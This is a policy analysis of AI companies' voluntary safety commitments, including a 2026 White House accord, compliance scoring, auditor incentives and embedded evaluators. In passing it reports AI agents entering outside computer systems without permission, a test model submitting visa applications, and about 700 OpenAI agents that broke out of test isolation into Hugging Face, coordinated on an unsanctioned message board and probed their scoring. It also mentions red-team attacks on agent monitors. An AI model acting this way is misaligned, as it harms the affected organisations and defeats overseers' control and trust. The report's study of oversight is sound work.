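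Each company promised to take four steps:

- Monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
- Give an internal team the power to check these controls and make sure that the company fixes any problems.
- Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work.
- Appoint an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

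The companies made the promise about hacking in response to real events. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had reported similar incidents. The companies had promised in 2023 to test whether their models could help someone attack a computer, and by 2026 they also promised that the models would not attack computers unprompted.

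The accord requires companies to fix problems, which the 2023 commitments did not clearly require. But it sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. None of its four steps requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government. A company could satisfy the wording with weak controls, as long as they work as the company intended.

The accord carries no penalty, although Trump called it "morally binding". The 2023 White House text said that AI would require new laws. The accord is more tentative, saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, according to the text quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The companies committed to the steps whether or not a law follows.

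### Oversight and the December deadlines

In October 2026 Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

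The leaders of the task force warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". They named no penalty and did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official building the incident-reporting system, confirmed in September that Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk. A company may hesitate to report its mistakes to an official whose department is fighting it in court.

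The accord contained no dates, but the task force and the six companies agreed to some on 3 December. Those dates are listed below, with the main questions they leave open.

| Step | Deadline | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Announce a plan and timetable by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be, and when the controls must be fully working |
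| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | How large it must be, and whether it can stop a release |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | What the auditor may see, when the work must be finished, and who will read the results |
| Board committee | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 | What follows if the committee finds that the company has broken the accord |

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to produce plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks by the end of the year. Faisal notes that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor, although the September text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This should save time, but officials will learn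 less about how the companies differ if all six reply together.

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. The deadlines make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, but a company could meet all of them without making any model safer.

### How the agreements compare

| Agreement | How specific | Deadline | Who checks | What happens on breach | How a company leaves |
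|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Eight promises, few of them measurable | None | No official body | No penalty | No procedure; the promises end when similar regulations take effect |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Thresholds that each company sets for itself | Publish a framework by February 2025 | Mainly the company itself | No penalty | No procedure; a company can also rewrite its thresholds |
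| Chinese commitments, 2024 | Testing, openness and data security, with little on red lines | None announced | No named inspector; a ministry-guided alliance leads the effort | No announced penalty, but the state could regulate | No announced procedure |
| CAISI testing agreements, 2024–2026 | Access to models; detailed terms not announced | Tests can take place before release | CAISI | No announced penalty | No announced procedure |
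| Federal review scheme, June 2026 | Details secret | Up to 30 days before release | Federal officials | The scheme gives no power to block a release | A company can choose not to submit a model |
| White House accord, 2026 | Four steps, with standards left to each company | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor the company hires; the task force follows progress | No penalty | No procedure |

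None of these agreements combines a published standard with an outside check whose results are public. The Seoul agreement produced published standards but no inspector. CAISI can inspect models, but the public does not know what a developer must do about the results. The accord brings in an auditor but leaves each company to write the standards the auditor will apply.

The lack of exit rules also weakens the promises, because a company can stop complying without telling anyone. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, requires a state to give three months' notice and explain why it is leaving. A similar clause in an AI agreement would place very little burden on an honest company. Companies could still leave, but customers, staff and officials would have notice and time to respond.

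### The case for and against the accord

Supporters see the accord as a flexible start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered. Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also complained in the institute's *Cato’s Londoño* that the White House had not explained what its unpublished voluntary testing scheme was meant to achieve. The companies' commitments under the accord, by contrast, are public.

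Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said the accord balances regulation with room to innovate, including in safety (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord may also be easier to keep current than legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" an earlier congressional report on AI (Duball). Detailed legislation could age just as badly, whereas the companies agreed to meet regularly and update their standards. That flexibility helps the public only if the companies use it to tighten the standards, and they could equally loosen them.

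Critics doubt that companies will police themselves well. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, pointed to the recent hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the harm, because the public suffers the consequences of the developers' decisions. The accord does nothing to change that competition or slow development, and Trump promised on the day of the signing that he would "never stifle" the technology.

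Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies were already taking some of the steps, or had promised them before. A promise to continue existing work is easy to make and reveals little. It can still be useful if it stops a company from abandoning that work later, or if it brings a lagging company up to the level of the others. If the auditors are free to report what they find, the accord could improve safety more at whichever of the six companies had the weakest controls in September than at those that already invited outside evaluators.

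## How far AI companies have kept their promises

To judge whether a company kept a promise, one must first decide what counts as keeping it. The 2023 White House commitments are hard to grade as written. For instance, a promise to work on "protecting children" doesn't specify how much a company must do.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes three ways a reviewer can assess a vaguely worded promise. The simplest is to grade the promise as written, which leaves a lot to the reviewer's interpretation. The reviewer can instead break the promise down into specific measures that a company either has or lacks, or rate how well developed the company's processes are.

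*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 signatories on each. A company normally earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time, so the indicators removed much of the ambiguity but not all of it.

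### One indicator from promise to score

To protect their model weights, the companies promised "a robust insider threat detection program", in line with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Such a programme looks for employees who might steal or leak a model. Wang and colleagues simplified this to whether the company runs such a programme for its models or AI services.

Anthropic earned the point for insider threat detection because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider risk programme. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to its customers but scored zero because the researchers found no evidence that it used this to protect its own AI systems. Amazon and OpenAI also scored zero for lack of evidence. Palantir got the point by default because the researchers did not think it developed frontier models.

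The test left out the word "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets because outsiders could judge neither. Anthropic earned its point for describing a programme, whether or not the programme would catch a thief. It later narrowed one of its security standards to exclude sophisticated insiders, but that change alone would not have lost it the point under this test.

### The White House scores

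OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple came last with four points, or 13%. The average was 53.3%. Unless stated otherwise, the figures here come from the detailed results of the revised paper.

| Commitment | Average score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Half of the companies made no such content and got full marks by default |
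| Publish reports on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do, but only five reported tests for severe risks |
| Research risks to society | 55% | The indicators were broad, and any constructive step could earn a point |
| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a suitable forum, but only two had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government |
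| Red-team models | 35% | Only two companies covered every risk named in the promise |
| Build AI that helps with society's problems | 35% | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 23% | Ten companies scored zero |

The abstract that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025 gives slightly different figures, with an average of 52% overall and 17% for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. Most of the difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks for weight security by default in the detailed table but is among the failures in the abstract. Without Palantir, the average for weight security is 18%, so the abstract's 17% is the better guide to how much security the companies had shown.

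Default points also inflate the overall average, which falls to about 47% without the commitment on AI-generated sound and images. However, the low score for red-teaming partly reflects strict rules of evidence. Salesforce had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero because nothing public showed that they covered the risks named in the commitment.

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier ModelForum, an industry group. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Some of that gap comes from the scoring method, because membership itself could earn a company points on two of the 30 indicators, but this explains at most 7 percentage points. The forum's members are also among the largest and most advanced developers, with more staff to test models and write reports.

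### What the scores leave open

Wang and colleagues counted silence as failure, although only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security might say little about it to avoid helping thieves. The researchers accepted this but pointed out that at least one company had disclosed something on every security indicator. A company that scored zero for weight security may therefore still have protected its models, but the public has no evidence that it did.

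The opposite error is also possible, because a company can describe a practice but follow it badly. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct undermined those steps. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

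Companies had unequal time to comply. The first seven signed in July 2023, the next eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024, about five months before the cut-off. Apple's late start may help to explain why it came last. But the first two groups signed only two months apart, which can't explain much of the gap between the July 2023 group's average of 69% and the September group's 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July 2023 companies' existing business practices fitted the promises better.

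Some low scores may not reflect broken promises. Depending on when a company signed, the commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's best or the company's own best. The researchers scored each company on its flagship model instead, with good reason, because the official scope would have left little to examine at some companies. But a company could fairly reply that the commitments never covered its flagship.

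The hardest problem is working out what the companies would have done without the pledge. Nobody scored them the same way before they signed, or scored similar companies that never signed. The EPA's 33/50 programme had the same weakness, because reductions made before it began counted towards its goal. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after a pledge, explaining what they did to meet each promise and whether they changed anything. Scoring companies on the day they sign would help even more, by giving later scores a baseline.

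The study does give a good idea of *q*, the chance in the keeping condition that others discover a breach. When ten companies publish nothing about how they protect their model weights, outsiders have almost no chance of noticing if one of them lets that protection lapse.

### The Seoul record

The main promise from the Seoul summit was to publish a safety framework, which is easier to check. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that other companies had joined the 16 original signatories by 7 February 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline for publishing the frameworks as 10 February 2025.

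By December 2025, 12 of the eventual 20 signatories had published a frontier AI safety policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped develop the idea of such policies.

| Record | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before signing | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Published one after the Seoul summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
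| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The last two groups come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which tracks the signatories. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

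Several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published their frameworks in the last days before the Paris summit. That timing is some of the best evidence that a voluntary commitment has changed what AI companies do, since nothing else obliged them to publish that week. xAI published only a draft by the deadline. It said it would finish the policy within three months but took about six.

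The companies had promised to do more than publish a document. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found in February 2025 that most of the original signatories had failed to meet at least one part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The group named Meta alongside Mistral and xAI, although Meta had published a framework. Under this strict standard, a company that missed one detail would fail along with a company that did nothing.

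All 12 frameworks that METR compared describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and only seven commit the company to testing models in a way that doesn't underestimate what they can do.

The most demanding part of the Seoul text was the promise not to proceed with a model that was too risky. Nine frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only six companies, fewer than a third of the signatories, included both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. By July 2026 the first four had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

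The frameworks that remain are often too vague to enforce. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave low scores, which they say may be natural in such a young field. But they also found many commitments so vague that outsiders could not predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

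### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

A company can also fail to keep a promise on time. On 25 March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, a document similar to a system card. It published a six-page card about three weeks later. Critics called the card thin and noted that it did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. More detailed results followed.

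Google defended itself by saying that the model was still experimental and that it would publish full documentation when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it stood by its testing and reporting.

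Google's commitments were too vague to establish who was right. In 2023 it promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant public releases, and in Seoul it promised to be open about how it was carrying out its commitments. Neither text set a deadline or specified whether an "experimental" version counted as a release. A company can call a new model "experimental", give it to millions of people and postpone the report. The delay mattered because the first weeks after a release are when outsiders most need to know how a model was tested.

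The letter also shows how little anyone can do about a disputed promise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) takes three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: others can see what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. Outsiders could see that the card was late because the model was available without one. But the parliamentarians who signed the letter could only ask for an explanation, and no body had the power to rule on whether Google's answer was good enough.

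### The election accord

In February 2024, technology companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They agreed to work on detecting and labelling such content, respond to it on their platforms, and be open with the public about their policies.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed the accord a year later. It found that companies had reported taking some steps, but that the reporting was uneven and outsiders could not independently check it. The elections gave these promises a natural date for a final assessment, which most AI commitments lack, but the accord set no common measure of success. If one company counts the posts it removed and another counts the images it labelled, nobody can tell which did better or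 how much deceptive content both missed.

### A percentage that nobody could check

A company's promise may be hard to check even when it includes a number. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to its Superalignment team. The team was later estimated to have received around 1–2%, but this figure is hard to compare with the pledge, because the pledge didn't cover computing power that OpenAI acquired later.

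Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by the date of the pledge, so that it owed the team 20. If its total then grew to 1,000 units, those 20 would be only 2% of it. A share of 2% could therefore mean that OpenAI had kept its promise in full or had delivered a tenth of it, depending on whether the investigators used the later total or the original one. Unlike the percentage alone, the reported refusals to hand over chips suggest that OpenAI broke its promise.

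To check the pledge, an outsider would have needed to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured when it made the pledge, how quickly it was supposed to hand over the team's share, and whether an old chip counted as much as a new one. They would also have needed a rule for which work qualified, because without one the company could have reached 20% by relabelling existing product research.

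### Safety and transparency indexes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies more broadly. The fourth edition of its index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Seven outside experts read evidence from the period up to 3 June and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

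| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies assessed in both editions, four did worse and only Meta did better. The top grade has barely changed since the first edition in 2024, when Anthropic led with a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, according to grades quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The weakest area in 2026 was "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in this area, and six of the nine failed.

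These grades measure how responsible the experts think a company is, not whether it kept its promises. A company that promised little and did little would fail without breaking a promise. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators, and they had to assume that companies' official reports were true. Some indicators reflect the institute's own priorities. For example, companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence. xAI did not return the survey this time, so part of its fall may reflect missing information.

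The institute reports that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring statements that did not match their companies' commercial behaviour or positions on legislation. It concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place.

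The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. The researchers had revised the indicators and the list of companies by then, so the fall does not prove that the same companies became that much more secretive. But it does not support the idea that openness would keep improving on its own.

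IBM scored 95 in that last edition, far above the average, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Yet IBM had scored only 53% on the White House commitments and had not published a full safety framework after the Seoul summit. A company can be very open about its models without keeping its specific promises, so a high place in one ranking is weak evidence of a high place in another.

### Which promises companies keep

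The commitment on public reporting allows the cleanest comparison, because it covered several kinds of information that companies could publish in the same document. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, and 15 listed inappropriate uses. Only five reported safety evaluations for severe risks, and the same number reported the results of attempts to make their models misbehave. Describing a model's abilities helps sell it, and listing forbidden uses helps protect the company if a customer misuses it, but publishing safety test results may put customers off.

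Cost is also part of the explanation, since a company has to run a serious safety test before it can report one. Smaller companies may also have had models too weak to need tests for severe risks. But cost doesn't explain why eight companies had no reward scheme for people who found faults in their AI systems. Such schemes are cheap compared with training a model, and many technology companies already ran them for ordinary software, but an AI scheme invites strangers to find embarrassing faults.

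The vagueness of a promise is a limited guide to how well companies kept it. The broad promise to research risks to society scored 55%, well above the fairly precise promise to reward people who report weaknesses. Under that broad promise, however, only two companies showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, the staff who handle misuse and harmful content. Companies can easily claim to have kept a vaguely worded promise, but the vague wording does not reduce what they promised to do.

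The Seoul record suggests that companies are most likely to keep a promise when it has a deadline and requires something visible and fairly easy, such as publishing a document. They are least likely to keep one that might stop them from selling a model, as the retreat from pledges to pause shows. Both results fit the keeping condition.

Commercial value fits the pattern best, with cost close behind, but sixteen or twenty companies are too few to separate these explanations with any precision, especially since promises that cost little to keep also tend to be the ones that help sales. Based on this record, the six companies in the 2026 accord will probably form their safety teams and hire their auditors by 31 December, but there is much less reason to expect them to let those teams and auditors delay a profitable model.

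## Outside auditors and other checks

Even a heavy penalty won't deter a company from breaking a promise if outsiders would never find out. Researchers who score AI companies from public documents often can't tell whether a company broke a promise or kept it without saying so. Auditors who can see a company's records and question its staff could raise the chance of discovery, q, but only if the promise is specific enough to check and the auditors are free to report what they find.

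### What makes a promise checkable

A checkable promise defines an act, sets a date for it, and specifies what evidence will count. It also gives an outsider access to that evidence and leaves someone free to report a failure. In 2023 the companies that signed the White House commitments promised "a robust insider threat detection program" to protect their model weights. The table shows, with invented details, how that promise could be rewritten so that outsiders could check it.

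| What the promise needs | 2023 promise | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| A defined act | Run a "robust" programme | Alert security staff within an hour whenever anyone copies unreleased weights without two officers' approval |
| A date | None | From 1 July 2027 |
| Evidence | None specified | The results of ten unannounced attempts to copy dummy weights |
| Access | None promised | Outside testers get ordinary staff accounts and the security logs |
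| Someone free to report failure | Nobody named | The testers publish how many attempts the company caught, and the company cannot change or withhold the number |

Ten attempts are enough to expose a poor system. A system that catches 95% of unauthorised copies has about a 60% chance of catching all ten, while one that catches half has about a one-in-a-thousand chance. Publishing the number would help thieves little, because it doesn't reveal how the testers got through. A company could still tighten its security temporarily when it expected a test, so the attempts would have to continue at unpredictable times.

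### Who picks and pays the auditor

An auditor has a reason to go easy on a company that chose and pays it. Suppose an audit firm expects to earn $10 million from a client over the next five years, and will lose the contract if it reports a failure. If a false report has a 10% chance of being discovered and would then cost the firm $50 million in other business, the expected penalty is only $5 million. The keeping condition applies to the audit firm too, and here the firm does better by hiding the failure. It can do this without lying outright, by choosing easier tests or describing a serious failure as room for improvement.

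The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting plants had to hire private auditors and send the audit reports to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial there with 473 plants. About half of the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, and in the second year the researchers paid auditors more for accurate reports.

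Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. Plants audited under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The heaviest polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

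The trial can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together. Random assignment and central payment reduced what an auditor could gain by favoring a plant, and the repeat measurements made a false report more likely to be detected.

### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest applies to AI too, since a developer that picks its own auditor can replace a critical one. But comparable measurements are much harder to make for AI. An engineer can return to a chimney and compare a reading with a legal limit. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI developers' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. There is also no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. If two AI auditors disagreed, one might be dishonest, or they might have judged the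 same evidence differently.

Repeat checks would therefore work best on simple facts, such as whether a developer ran a promised test before release. For harder questions, Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, wants outsiders to act more like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers could then judge the evaluator as well as the company.

Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish a plant after a bad report. The White House accord gives nobody that power over an AI company, so more truthful audits might not improve conduct as much. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified auditors, and that pool is small for the most advanced models.

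### The embedded assessors of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Inside access matters because some problems arise long before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind OpenAI's recent hacking incident. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

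The terms of four arrangements differ considerably.

| Arrangement | Access | Payment | What the outsiders can publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | None for its assessment of AI research, apart from free use of Anthropic's models | Its conclusions, and whether redactions affected them | Non-public information, but it cannot veto a report |
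| Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | A nearly unredacted report | Not ruled out, but reviewers should not depend entirely on AI companies | Criticism of the report and its redactions | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a few models and selected tests and records | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs | Its methods, and findings on released models | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
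| AVERI with Google | A secure test of one model, without seeing its weights | None | The method; nobody published a score | The detailed results, which went to Google in confidence |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's new access in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team received company equipment and workspace. METR had already begun studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the study and held about fifteen interviews.

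METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also had the right to tell readers about the redactions, so they at least know how much they are taking on trust.

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. For one review, it saw five passages that were left out of the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic asks its reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report. Its policy bars reviewers with a financial stake in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there.

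METR reviewed the August 2026 report and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it contradicted Anthropic by finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). Such public disagreement makes it harder for a company to deny that its models have reached a threshold.

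OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and delays before publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

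METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire also plans to publish findings, but an evaluator that mainly serves a company's own researchers is a weak check on that company's promises.

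These arrangements fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the participating Transluce staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish which requests it made and which OpenAI refused.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one critic said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. The promise of "employee-like access" could never be checked, because employees' own access varies so much.

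An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still depend on it for access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, which no outsider could have tested without their consent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public counts against the strongest version of this criticism, but it doesn't show how METR would behave if Anthropic threatened to withdraw its access.

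AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, tries to limit its financial dependence on frontier AI companies by refusing cash from them and their executives, but it accepts credits for free use of several developers' models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. The credits are worth less to AVERI than a fee because it can't pay salaries with them, but losing them could still make its work harder.

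### What outsiders established at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research then worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings. OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to the conclusions except those noted in the report.

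The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how their test calculated its scores. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the investigation was unpaid and that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. AI auditors may therefore have to check that records are genuine before relying on them.

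In six days, the investigators reconstructed much of what happened but did not explain its origins. According to MINT Research, the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and how OpenAI could fix it. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. The break-in was already known when METR arrived, so the case provides little evidence of how often outsiders would discover an incident that a company kept quiet.

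Outsiders can also test a safeguard before anything goes wrong. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which evaluators attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. The evaluators found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. Like the dummy weights in the rewritten promise, such tests show whether a safeguard works, not just whether a company has one.

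### Whistleblowers, journalists and rivals

Employees and journalists also expose misconduct, often more successfully than auditors. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of them and journalists 13%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the main securities regulator. Employees revealed a much larger share in health care, where whistleblowers can often collect rewards under American law for exposing fraud against the government. An employee of an AI company who reveals a broken voluntary promise can usually expect no such reward.

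Staff can notice things that nobody thought to have an auditor check. The shortfall in OpenAI's promised computing power became public because insiders talked to reporters. But companies can use financial pressure to discourage staff from speaking out. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it.

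Anthropic's scaling policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously, and the company promises not to retaliate or use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. It also shares unredacted Risk Reports with its regular-clearance staff, which means many of them could notice if the public version was misleading. However, if Anthropic confirms a serious breach, under the policy it must tell its board but only "may" tell the public.

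Journalists can publish without the company's permission, which embedded assessors generally can't, but they depend on leaks and can seldom inspect the records themselves. Rival companies have the skill to test a model on the day of its release and a commercial motive to expose its faults. That motive is also a reason to treat their accusations with some suspicion, and a rival that has fallen short in the same way may prefer to keep quiet.

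### Proving good conduct without revealing secrets

In November 2026 a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the missing material because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

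The refusal is difficult for outsiders to judge. Information that helps rivals train better models is worth money to Anthropic, and publishing it could also intensify the AI race. A company that cared only about profit might therefore redact many of the same passages as one that cared only about safety.

One solution is to give the full findings to a smaller audience. Transluce will send its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That helps if the committee is willing to confront OpenAI's management, but a government testing body would be a more convincing recipient because it is outside the company.

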